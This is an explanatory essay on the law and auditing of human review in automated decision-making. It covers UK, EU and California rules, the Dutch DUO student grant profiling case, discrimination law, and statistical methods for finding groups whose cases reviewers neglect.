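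The reforms removed the old Article 22's general restriction on solely automated decisions, a change that Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* explained while the bill was before Parliament. According to Computer Weekly, Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee that the government's approach and the Act had "decimated people's protections against automated decision-making".

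The definition in Article 22A fits the individual reading better than the old wording did, because it refers to human involvement in "the taking of the decision". A reviewer who worked carefully on group A's claims took no part in deciding group B's. The government could still complicate this reading through Article 22D, for example by specifying that a certain kind of review procedure always counts as meaningful involvement.

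If the benefits office were in Britain, the individual reading would usually give the 2,000 claimants in group B a right to information and to a human review on request, without making the automated decisions unlawful in themselves. This suits selective automation quite well, because the people whom reviewers neglected could ask for the attention that others had already received. But if the office believes that its reviewers examined every file, it will not realise that it made automated decisions, so it will not inform group B, and few of them will know to ask for a review.

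The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, wrote its guidance on AI under the old Article 22. It expects reviewers to take an active part, weigh and interpret each recommendation, and have the authority and competence to go against it. An organisation can test this properly only by looking at how reviewers handle particular cases.

In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a similar view, writing that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and enough time to act on that view.

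The committee's standard would rule out many reviews that appear adequate, such as those in which the reviewer sees only the software's summary of a claim. But the report only contains recommendations, including a call for an AI Bill. The government's deadline for responding has passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

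### Proposed changes to Article 22

The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that it published in November 2025. The rewrite was still a proposal when the Dutch regulator fined Uber in August 2026. It would turn the right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. PPC Land reports that it would also make clear that an organisation can automate a decision even if a person could have made it.

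At present, a company that relies on the contract exception has to show that automation is necessary. In a partly reviewed process where staff decide group A's applications by hand, group B's applicants can argue that staff could have decided theirs too. The proposed clarification would greatly weaken that argument. Courts would still have to determine which decisions were solely automated, because the conditions and safeguards would apply only to those.

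Regulators may soon face the question again in hiring, where early filters are common. The European Data Protection Board plans an enforcement action on recruitment in 2027, and investigators could use it to ask employers what happens to applications that no recruiter opens.

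## Human review duties in other laws

Article 22 restricts decisions in which no person takes a meaningful part, while several other laws require a person to take part. Whether these laws help a group whose cases nobody examines depends on what the duty covers, which may be every decision, decisions with a certain outcome, or the system as a whole.

Suppose that an organisation covered by one of these laws has staff review group A's cases and lets software settle group B's.

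| Law | What the duty attaches to | Result for group B |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The system, except in remote biometric identification | Probably no breach if staff supervise the system overall |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Suspensions, terminations and similarly harmful decisions | Breach |
| California's privacy regulations | Significant decisions without human involvement | Lawful, but group B gets notice and usually a right to opt out |
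| California's SB 947 | Disciplinary and termination decisions | Breach |
| California's SB 1120 | Denials, delays and changes of care on medical grounds | Breach |

All five are harder to enforce if a reviewer signs group B's files without reading them.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main statute on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including many that organisations use for hiring, credit and welfare benefits. The current text of *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output "in any particular situation". But Article 14 does not generally require anyone to look at each output.

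Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024). Deployers otherwise remain free to organise their own staff and resources.

A benefits office could therefore probably let software settle all of group B's claims if trained staff monitored the system and could stop it. A regulator might object that oversight must aim to minimise risks to fundamental rights, which staff can hardly do if they never see the software's errors on group B's claims. However, the regulator would need evidence of those errors to make that argument.

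Article 26 is more useful when reviewers sign files they cannot assess. A reviewer who cannot read a claimant's medical letters arguably lacks the necessary competence for that claim, even if they handle other claims well.

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. This duty applies to every identification, so checking most people carefully would not excuse skipping the rest. But EU or national law can waive the second check for police, border and asylum authorities on the grounds that the requirement is disproportionate.

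None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but standards and national authorities were not ready, so the EU postponed them. The amending regulation, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, sets these dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and benefits.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.
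- **2 August 2030** for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities.

The duties apply to other systems in use before the start date only if the design of those systems changes significantly. A private lender could therefore keep using an unchanged 2026 scoring system indefinitely without having to meet them.

The amendments also let deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias if this is strictly necessary and they follow strict safeguards. This could help an office find out whether its reviewers neglect a group, but the new provision does not require it to check.

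Regulators are starting to ask for measurements. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's note, describes a checklist from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises the EU's own institutions. The checklist includes error-detection rates, override frequency and reaction times. DLA Piper's summary does not mention separate figures for each group. Without them, the benefits office's 8% override rate would look satisfactory.

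### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (EUR-Lex, 2024), covers companies that organise work through an app or website, such as ride-hailing and delivery platforms. It requires any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm, to be "taken by a human being".

This duty applies to every decision that has a particular kind of outcome. A platform breaches it each time software decides a suspension, even if staff decide most suspensions. Uber said it suspended drivers automatically for suspected fraud and had a person look at the cases later. The rule would prohibit this because it has no exception for short suspensions.

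The directive is less clear about what a person must do to "take" a decision. It requires staff who oversee and evaluate automated systems to have competence, training and authority, but does not expressly require the same of whoever signs a suspension. A platform might therefore argue that signing a decision counts as taking it.

Software can still make less drastic decisions alone. If it offers one group of drivers worse-paid rides, nobody has to approve each offer. But according to *Directive Summary Platform Work Directive* (2024), by Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, workers have a right to an explanation of any decision that significantly affects them and that an automated system took "or supported". They can also request a review. Because these rules cover decisions that software only supports, a platform cannot avoid them by adding a token reviewer, as it might try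 to do under Article 22.

At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate, with workers' representatives, how individual automated or software-supported decisions affect workers, including their equal treatment. If they find a high risk of discrimination, they must take steps to prevent it, which may mean changing or abandoning the system. This evaluation may be the part of the directive most likely to expose selective automation, but it could miss the problem if the platform compares only how often it suspends each group and not how reviewers handled the cases.

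Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2831* (2024).

### California's rules for businesses and employers

California's privacy agency adopted regulations on automated decision-making technology in 2025. Businesses already using it for significant decisions, including hiring and lending, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The regulations apply when a business uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

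That definition covers careless sign-offs, because a reviewer who never analyses group B's files does not count as involved in those decisions. The consequences are milder than a ban, since the business must tell people about the technology beforehand and usually let them opt out, although it can sometimes offer an appeal to a person instead. As in Britain, a business that wrongly believes its reviewers read every file will not know that it owes group B these rights.

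SB 947, signed by California's governor on 30 September 2026, goes further for people who already have a job. Before its enactment, a California Senate press release described it as the first such law in the United States. From 1 July 2027, an employer "shall not rely solely" on an automated system when making a disciplinary or termination decision, according to GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). If the employer relies primarily on the system, a person must corroborate the decision. If that person cannot corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

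Suppose a warehouse's software recommends 1,000 warnings for idle time in a year, 900 for day staff and 100 for night staff. Managers speak to each day worker before deciding, but sign the night workers' warnings immediately. The duty applies to each decision, so the managers' care with the 900 day-staff warnings is no defence for how they handled the other 100.

But the employer could easily fix this. A manager may corroborate a warning using "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS [automated decision system] output". The manager could open the night worker's scanner log, see the same idle minutes that the software counted and confirm the warning, even if a broken scanner had made the log wrong.

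*No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) makes a similar objection and describes a dispute about an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore. In a letter published in 2019, a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the company's system generated warnings and terminations without input from supervisors. Amazon denied that software fired people and said that supervisors could override the process. But their ability to override it is weak evidence of how often they examined a case.

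An earlier version of the bill was stricter and required an "independent investigation" whenever software assisted with such a decision, according to an analysis of the California Legislature's *SB 947*. The final law requires corroboration only if the employer relies primarily on software, and does not define "primarily". An employer might rely primarily on software for night staff but not for day staff, so whether the law requires corroboration could depend on whose decisions a court counts, as in the German credit-scoring case.

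SB 947 does help with proof, because once someone shows that an employer used an automated system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must show either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The employer therefore has a reason to record what managers did in each case, including the night workers' cases.

Workers cannot sue under the law. The bill history in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that earlier versions would have let them, but the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors are now responsible for enforcement. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, or $50,000 for the 100 night workers if each decision counts as one violation. The duty does not cover hiring, so it does not protect an applicant whom software rejects at 1:50 a.m.

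### Health insurance denials

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent health professional must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

Of the five laws, this one is the clearest about what the reviewer must examine. Doctors who signed denials in batches without opening patients' files, as Cigna's reportedly did, would not comply with it. An insurer could not excuse unread denials for one diagnosis by pointing to careful reviews for other diagnoses. But the review duty does not cover denials on other grounds, such as a policy exclusion, and insurers can still automate approvals.

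Another California bill, *SB 1248*, took a similar approach to state agencies. According to an analysis of the bill, a person would have to review any output suggesting that someone was ineligible before the agency acted against them. Such a duty protects group B from unreviewed refusals. It may not help a claimant whom software approves for $400 a month when she should get $600, because an agency may not recognise an approval as adverse.

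### Green's critique of human oversight

These laws assume that reviewers can recognise a wrong recommendation if they have the authority and information to examine it. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that they usually cannot. He examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other texts on human oversight, and sorted them by their main demand:

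- 20 restricted solely automated decisions.
- 14 emphasised human discretion.
- 7 asked for "meaningful" human input, including the original proposal for the AI Act.

Green first objects that the evidence supports none of these approaches. People struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and automation bias can persist even after training. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Governments often adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which can be harder than making their own.

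Green's second objection is that oversight rules make poor systems easier to adopt and shift the blame to junior staff. After Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigation and not the technology, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds that the people who chose to buy and use the system were most responsible.

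He proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages. An agency must first justify in writing that an algorithm suits the decision, and show by experiment that the planned human review works. The experiments could start with members of the public and move on to the professionals who would use the system. The public or a democratically accountable body must then approve the plan before the agency can use the algorithm.

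Testing reviewers beforehand would be clearly better than assuming that they can do the job, but an experiment that reports only average performance could miss a group that reviewers neglect. Green also wants agencies to keep monitoring the system after launch, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities. That would reveal group B's zero override rate if reviewers signed its files. To find files that never reached a reviewer, agencies would also need to track automation rates by group. The proposal covers only governments, so it would not apply to employers, insurers or platforms.

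### Whether a weak duty is better than none

Defenders of these laws can reply that imperfect review still catches some mistakes. Green does not want algorithms to run without people, and he acknowledges that Allegheny County's call workers corrected many errors. Even a weak duty can give people a basis for a legal challenge. The Amsterdam drivers could challenge Uber's symbolic reviews because the law gave them rights against automated decisions.

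The reply is convincing if the organisation would use the software anyway. A manager who only glances at a scanner log may at least notice that it belongs to someone else. The reply is much less convincing if the promise of human review persuades a city council to approve a system it would otherwise reject. People could then be worse off than if the law had never promised review.

For selective automation, it also matters whose cases the duty covers. Under SB 947, a regulator can ask what a manager did about one night worker's warning, though the check the law requires is weak. An organisation asked the same question under the AI Act's general oversight duty may be able to answer by showing that people reviewed everyone else's cases carefully.

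## Whether unequal access to human review is unfair or unlawful

A group whose cases nobody reviews may have two different complaints. The first is that its members get worse results than other people, for instance because the software wrongly refuses more of them. The second is that nobody considered them as individuals, while someone read other people's files carefully. They may object to this even if their results are just as good. Lawyers are familiar with the first complaint, but the second is harder to assess because it implies that even a correct decision can wrong someone.

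### The case for individual consideration

In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) defends "individual justice", the idea that each case deserves to be assessed on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgment can meaningfully provide this, because even an accurate model's prediction is a generalisation from earlier cases.

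Machine-learning researchers use a similar phrase, "individual fairness", for the rule that a model should treat similar people similarly. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, points out that individual justice contradicts this rule. Software that gives the same answer to everyone with the same data satisfies individual fairness perfectly, but it does so by comparing people. A more accurate model would not resolve the complaint about consideration either. Sabera, in *Beyond “Fairness”*, similarly argues that making criminal justice risk scores fairer and more accurate does not satisfy the right to be treated as an individual.

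The best objection is that a human reviewer may be more biased or less accurate than the software. Most of the bail judges in the study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. A reviewer who relies on a stereotype is also generalising, usually from worse evidence than the software has, so the claimant gets human attention without individual consideration. A language model can now read a claimant's letter and respond to facts the form didn't cover, which weakens the practical case for a human reader. But people who think they are owed a decision from someone who can be held responsible for it would still have a complaint.

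Suppose an office receives 1,000 claims from each of two groups. Reviewers decide group A's claims, and software decides group B's. In each group, 20 people have an unusual circumstance that matters to their claim but the software does not account for.

| | Errors in 980 ordinary claims | Errors in 20 unusual claims | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, reviewed | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Group B, automated | 10 | 20 | 30 |

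Group B's system makes fewer errors, so a claimant who did not know whether her case was unusual should prefer it. But the software gets every unusual case in group B wrong, and it will do so again next year however clearly those claimants explain their circumstances, because nobody reads their explanations.

The complaint about consideration is weak for the 980 ordinary claimants in group B. Few of them would want group A's reviewers, who would raise the errors in their cases from 10 to 45. The other 20 have a strong complaint, because the office could send unusual claims to a person and keep the software for ordinary ones. If reviewers did as well with the unusual claims as they did in group A, group B's errors would fall from 30 to 15. The unfairness is mainly that claimants cannot leave the automated route.

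### The Dutch student grant checks

Human attention can also be a burden, as it is for couples whom the Home Office's marriage tool refers to an official. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) lists psychological distress, stigma and false accusations among the harms to people whom governments profile as likely rule-breakers.

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, provides an unusually well-measured example. Dutch students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, currently by about €2,300 a year, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Students discriminated against by DUO to receive compensation*. Some students claim it while still living at home. In a letter to parliament, the education ministry, Ministerie van OCW (2024), described the four steps that DUO used to look for them between 2012 and 2023:

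1. Software gave every recipient risk points for age, type of education and distance from their parents' home, and sorted them into six categories.
2. DUO's staff went through the list, looked at each student's living situation and chose whom to visit.
3. An outside firm visited the address or made enquiries in the neighbourhood, then wrote a report.
4. DUO decided whether the student was entitled to the larger grant. If not, it reclaimed the money and could add a fine.

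*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that scored students from 0 to 180, with 60 or more counting as high risk. Vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents scored higher.

The formula did not use ethnicity, but two of its three factors acted as proxies for it. In 2014, more than 42% of the students who lived up to a kilometre from their parents had a non-European migration background (they or a parent were born outside Europe), compared with 11.1% of those who lived at least 50 kilometres away. These figures come from *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a study by the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit using data from the national statistics office. Vocational education had a similar effect. Age had the opposite effect, because students with this background were older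 on average and so got fewer points for youth.

The disparity grew at each step of the 2014 checks:

| | Students | Share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|
| All recipients of the larger grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Rated high risk by the software | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Visited | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Found to have misused the grant | 1,240 | 86.3% |

Students with a non-European background were twice as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk rating, 6.2 times as likely to be chosen for a visit, and three times as likely to get a visit that found nothing wrong.

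Staff added more to the gap than the software did. Among students with a high-risk rating, staff chose about 11.5% of those with a non-European background and 2.3% of the others. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. The working instructions, which for example told staff not to visit student houses, may have been responsible, but the study did not investigate the cause.

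Algorithm Audit could not determine whether students with a non-European background misused the grant more often than other students. The 2014 figures imply that DUO found misuse after about 60% of its visits to these students, compared with 17% of its visits to everyone else. If those findings were reliable, staff may have been good at spotting misuse, which would help defend the checks. But the findings came from the same process whose fairness is in question, and the random sample that could have provided an independent check was too small.

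Some of DUO's evidence was also poor. DUO lost about a quarter of the court cases over alleged misuse, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases*. Lawyers surveyed for the same investigation had defended 376 students, 367 of whom had a migration background.

The minister stopped the selection process in June 2023, after journalists reported the disparity, and DUO switched to random checks. The government apologised in March 2024. That October, a court in Overijssel annulled a decision against one student because the selection had indirectly discriminated, which made the evidence unlawful. In November, the ministry said it would reverse every fine and reclaim from the old process, for about 10,000 students. The Dutch data protection authority also found that DUO had no objective justification for its risk factors and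 had breached the GDPR, according to DataGuidance.

In April 2026 the ministry accepted that the state was liable for the damage. Ministerie van OCW (2026) sets out the compensation:

- About 12,000 students who had a visit but no penalty will each get an offer of €500.
- About 10,000 students who had to pay a fine or return money will each get an offer of €2,000 plus interest. They can ask for an individual assessment of their losses instead.

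The scheme will cost about €80 million, half of it for administration, and run until 2030. Some of the money will go to students who did misuse the grant, which the ministry accepts because it regards all the evidence as unlawfully obtained. The €500 offers compensate for the harm of an unjustified visit, even when the visit had no further consequences. Almost 99% of grant recipients in 2014 had no visit, and for them the lack of human attention was an advantage.

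In June 2026 a Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism advised the government to stop data-driven profiling in its services, according to Advalvas' *Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude* (2026).

### Applying discrimination law

Under EU law, a neutral practice that disproportionately disadvantages a protected group is indirect discrimination, unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Holstege and colleagues give the example of Spanish pension rules that disadvantaged part-time workers, more than 80% of whom were women. Britain's Equality Act 2010 has a similar test. A group that gets less human review would have to argue its case under such a test in several steps.

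A discrimination claim requires that the group be legally protected. The EU's race directive covers ethnic origin in employment, welfare and services, but not nationality as such. EU rules on age and disability discrimination mainly concern employment. British law includes nationality in its definition of race and also covers public services. Neither EU nor British law protects people merely because their claims are small or their files are simple, although these features may be proxies for protected ones.

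Next, the claimants must identify a practice that applies to everyone, such as a confidence threshold or an early filter. They do not have to explain why it affects their group more, as the UK Supreme Court held in *Essop v Home Office* (2017). In that case, older and ethnic minority staff passed a promotion test less often, and nobody knew why. If reviewers read some people's files less closely because of their ethnicity, the claim is for direct discrimination. A separate threshold for each ethnic group could also lead to a direct discrimination claim.

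A group whose results are as good as everyone else's will find disadvantage the hardest part of a claim to prove. The disadvantage is plain if the software wrongly refuses more of the group's members, or if human review means intrusive visits. It is much less clear whether losing a human reviewer is a disadvantage in itself. In *Shamoon v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (2003), the House of Lords held that a worker can suffer a detriment without any financial loss, if a reasonable worker would feel disadvantaged. A claimant could argue that a reasonable person would prefer to have a way to get the decision corrected in an unusual case. The organisation could reply that its reviewers make more mistakes than its software, so the group has lost nothing of value.

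The result can also depend on the comparison group. In the student grant checks, the ratio of 6.2 for being chosen for a visit comes from comparing all recipients. The ratio is 5.5 among students rated high-risk and 1.8 among those rated low-risk. Comparing students within a risk category treats the software's ratings as fair and leaves out the disparity those ratings created. Comparing all recipients is therefore better for a challenge to the whole process.

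An organisation could try to justify unequal review on the grounds that it saves money or time. Faster decisions are a legitimate aim, but saving money is rarely enough on its own. In *Heskett v Secretary of State for Justice* (2020), the English Court of Appeal held that an employer cannot justify discrimination solely by wanting to cut costs, although the need to live within a budget can count. The size of the saving also matters. In the earlier example of two groups with different automation rates, lowering group B's rate to match group A's added only 8% to the reviewers' work. An office would struggle to show that it needed to avoid such a small increase.

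The evidence did not support DUO's justification. Preventing misuse of grants was a legitimate aim, but random samples from 2014 and 2017 showed that age and type of education did not predict misuse well enough. Distance had some predictive value, but only for certain distances and among students in higher education. DUO had not based the selection process on validated research or properly evaluated it.

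Britain's benefits department has tried to assess a comparable system, which uses machine learning to refer some requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for further checks. Its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, considers the scale of fraud and how long referred claimants wait for their money to judge whether the model is "reasonable and proportionate". According to the IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), a watchdog for EU citizens' rights looked into possible nationality discrimination in these checks and closed the matter without further action, which is not a legal ruling that the checks are fair.

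American employment law works in a similar way. Once workers show disparate impact, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) is especially relevant to processes with several stages. Black employees had failed a written test more often than white employees, but the employer then promoted enough of the Black employees who passed that the overall results favoured Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that this did not excuse the test, because the law protects individuals and not just the group. By the same reasoning, an employer could not defend a discriminatory early filter by hiring more of the applicants who got past it. But the employees in *Teal* had lost their chance of promotion, so the case does not help people who had no human reader but got the same result as those who did.

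Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate impact law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give these cases low priority, and that September the federal employment commission decided to close its pending disparate impact complaints. The order did not change the statutes, so workers can still sue, as Derek Mobley and the other applicants are suing Workday. People who apply for benefits are in a weaker position because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under the main federal law against race discrimination in publicly funded programmes. They depend on the agencies to act.

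No court in the EU, Britain or the United States appears to have decided whether giving a group less human review is discriminatory when its results are otherwise equal. A claimant today would do better to look for a difference between groups in results, or in how often the organisation corrects its mistakes.

### Why leaving out group data may not help

Organisations often try to avoid discrimination by removing data such as gender or ethnicity from a model. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows that this can increase disparity when a biased person makes the final decision.

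In the model, a person starts with a belief about how two groups differ and updates it after seeing a prediction. Suppose a reviewer believes that men average 70 on a test and women 50, when the true averages are 62 and 58. Software without gender data predicts 60 for everyone. This matches the overall average the reviewer expected, so the reviewer keeps the estimates of 70 and 50. If the software instead gives separate averages and the reviewer moves halfway towards them, the estimates become 66 and 54. The gap is 20 points when the software leaves out gender, compared with 12 when it includes it. If the software made the decision alone, leaving out gender would remove the gap.

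Gillis and colleagues also ran an experiment in which participants estimated people's scores on a mathematics test. Participants saw each person's age, gender and education, and the average score of similar people. When that average combined men and women, participants estimated that men scored higher overall, although women actually scored higher. When they saw separate averages for men and women, the gap in their estimates almost disappeared. The researchers call these results preliminary. They think participants misunderstood how education relates to performance for each gender, rather than simply rating women below men with similar profiles.

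In selective automation, an office can use the same model to decide some cases automatically and to inform reviewers on the rest. Removing gender from the model may reduce disparity among the automated cases but increase it among those that go to a reviewer. An office that tests only the model's predictions will miss the increase. Showing reviewers separate predictions for men and women carries a legal risk similar to that of group-specific thresholds.

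### Who asks for a review

A common remedy is to let anyone who gets an automated decision ask a person to review it. In the example with 20 unusual claims in group B, this would work well if all 20 people asked. If only 4 asked and reviewers corrected 3 of their decisions, 17 of the 20 would still be wrong. Reviewers corrected 15 such cases in group A without anyone having to ask.

Disadvantaged people may request human review less often. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that they often have fewer trusted guides and less knowledge of how institutions work, and that mistakes harm them more. This argument is theoretical, and there are few figures on who requests reviews.

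The Dutch student data come closest, and they do not show the expected gap. In 2014, students with a non-European background made up 86.3% of those whom DUO found to have misused the grant and 85.2% of those who objected to such a finding. In 2019 the shares were 75.8% and 79.3%. This suggests that students with a non-European background were about as likely to object as the others. DUO also upheld objections equally often whatever the student's background. But the two sets of students do not match exactly. In 2014 there were 1,290 objectors and only 1,240 findings of misuse, so the figures cannot give an objection rate for either group. These students also had a strong reason to object, since each had received a demand for money, whereas someone who gets slightly too little benefit may never notice.

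In April 2024 the minister sent a personal apology to about 5,000 people whom DUO had checked, but by November DUO had received only 23 requests to reopen closed cases. About 10,000 students were eventually due to have their penalties reversed. Many may not have known they could ask, or may not have thought it worth the effort after so many years.

The ministry told DUO to reverse the penalties in closed cases too, without waiting for requests. It later decided to offer compensation without requiring students to apply, which it said would also be simpler to administer. Up to 4,000 people who were visited during pilots of the checks between 2009 and 2012 will still have to come forward, because DUO does not have accurate records of who they are.

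## Finding unreviewed groups in decision records

An organisation may record every decision without recording what its reviewers did before signing it. An auditor then cannot tell from the signatures which groups' files the reviewers read.

### What to record for each case

To find groups whose cases nobody reviews, an auditor needs a log with these details of every case:

- the software's recommendation, as it stood before anyone changed it
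- whether a reviewer saw the case, and which reviewer
- which documents the reviewer opened
- how long the reviewer spent on the case
- the final decision
- the reason for any change
- the person's group, or a lawful substitute for it

Some software may overwrite its recommendation when a reviewer enters a different outcome. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed format for recording work that people share with AI agents, keeps the software's draft, the person's final version and the reason for the change as separate entries. It also distinguishes changes that refine a decision from changes that replace it. In one of its examples, a reviewer of an insurance claim keeps the software's decision about coverage but rewrites the explanation. An auditor who counted this as an ordinary override would wrongly conclude that the reviewer had corrected the decision.

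Two documents from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) can be used to judge such records. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) is a briefing on why human oversight fails and what might improve it. *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (May 2026) is a self-assessment for EU institutions. Besides override frequency and reaction times, it calls for decision logs, a record and analysis of every override, and figures on how often reviewers disagree with each other. No item covers which documents a reviewer opened or requires separate figures for each group. In a hospital radiology example, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for overseeing AI systems, lists incomplete logs and averages that hide important errors among the ways oversight can fail.

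The EDPS briefing comes closer to what an auditor needs, because it recommends choosing samples of cases that can reveal different effects on different groups. The checklist suggests sampling, for example, 10% of the logs and including both positive and negative outcomes. Sampling is a sensible way to choose files to reread, but a computer can calculate rates from the whole log. A 10% sample would include only about 40 cases from a group of 400, which is often too few to reveal such effects.

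Group membership is the hardest part of the log to obtain. The checklist recommends hiding sensitive data that reviewers do not need, and a reviewer who cannot see someone's ethnicity has less opportunity to act on it. If the law allows an organisation to hold the data, it can still store it separately and give only the auditor access.

The audit of DUO's student grant checks used totals instead of individual students' backgrounds. The national statistics office counted how many students of each background were in each category and released only those counts to the auditors. Holstege and colleagues explain that the office rounds the counts to the nearest ten and publishes nothing about groups of fewer than ten people. This works well for 250,000 students but badly for overrides in a small group. If there were four overrides in 50 cases, an unremarkable rate of 8%, the auditor would get no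 figure and could not tell whether there had been any overrides.

### What to compare, and in what order

Suppose an office compares a year of logged claims from four districts. Across all 7,000 claims, the automation rate is 38% and the override rate is 8.6%.

| District | Claims | Automation rate | Override rate | Median review time | Changes for / against the claimant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
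| North | 4,000 | 30% | 10% | 9 minutes | 190 / 90 |
| East | 1,000 | 85% | 10% | 9 minutes | 10 / 5 |
| South | 1,000 | 30% | 1% | 40 seconds | 5 / 2 |
| West | 1,000 | 30% | 10% | 9 minutes | 7 / 63 |

The automation rate comes first because the other measures describe only the cases that reached a reviewer. East's override rate and review time look normal, but they cover just 150 of its 1,000 claims. The auditor should also check what the office counts as a review. If reviewers signed 600 of South's 700 "reviewed" claims without opening them, software in effect decided 900 of its 1,000 claims, and South's automation rate should be 90%.

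The auditor next compares override rates, and South's is a tenth of the others. South's review time makes neglect a more likely explanation, since few people can check a benefit claim in 40 seconds. The median review time is a better guide than the average, because a few files left open over lunch can raise the average considerably. The auditor should also compare claims of the same type and length, because 40 seconds may be enough if South's claims are mostly one-page renewals.

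The difference between West and North appears only when the auditor separates overrides by direction. In West, 90% of the changes went against the claimant, compared with 32% in North. But reviewers can change a decision against a claimant only if the software recommended approval. If the software recommended approval for 630 of West's 700 reviewed claims and refusal for 70, then reviewers changed 10% of each kind, and most changes went against claimants because most recommendations were approvals. If it recommended 350 of each, reviewers reversed 18% of the approvals but only 2% of the refusals. The auditor therefore needs a separate override rate for each kind of recommendation.

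A single override rate can hide differences between groups because it counts lenient and harsh departures together. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that a sentencing tool used in Virginia would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it, but judges often departed from it and prevented some of that harm. According to *Man and machine*, departures associated with defendants' age, marital status or employment tended to be lenient, while race was associated with longer sentences for Black defendants.

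### How many cases are enough

South's rate of 1% comes from 700 reviewed claims, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Chance is a more plausible explanation in small groups.

Suppose reviewers override 8% of recommendations and treat every group alike. Each recommendation then has a 92% chance of remaining unchanged, so the chance that a group of 40 cases has no overrides is 0.92^40, or about 3.6%. By the usual 5% standard, one such group would look suspicious. But if an auditor checks 100 groups of 40, about three or four will probably have no overrides by luck.

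The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the 5% standard by the number of tests. For 100 groups, the standard becomes 0.05 ÷ 100 = 0.0005. The auditor then needs a group large enough that 0.92^n is no more than 0.0005, which gives

n ≥ ln(0.0005) ÷ ln(0.92) ≈ 91.2,

or 92 cases without an override. A single group tested alone would need 36.

The stricter standard also misses real problems. A group with 60 cases cannot fail the test, even if nobody opened any of its files. The better standard depends on what the auditor will do with the result. Rereading 40 files takes little time, so an internal auditor can use the 5% standard and reread the files of every flagged group, including those flagged by chance. A regulator who intends to accuse an organisation of neglecting a group should use the corrected standard or gather more evidence.

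A group with no overrides may also have a true override rate above zero, so that reviewers would change some recommendations if they saw enough similar cases. If the true rate is p, the chance of no overrides in n cases is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is a rough upper limit for the true rate. After 40 cases without an override, the limit is 7.5%, close to the office's overall rate of 8%. After 92 cases it is 3.3%, and after 300 it is 1%.

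For the same reason, auditors should look for groups with very few overrides as well as groups with none. If reviewers change 1% of a group's recommendations, 92 cases have a 60% chance of including at least one override, and a test for zeros would then miss the group. A group with exactly one override needs at least 121 cases to look suspicious by the standard for 100 tests.

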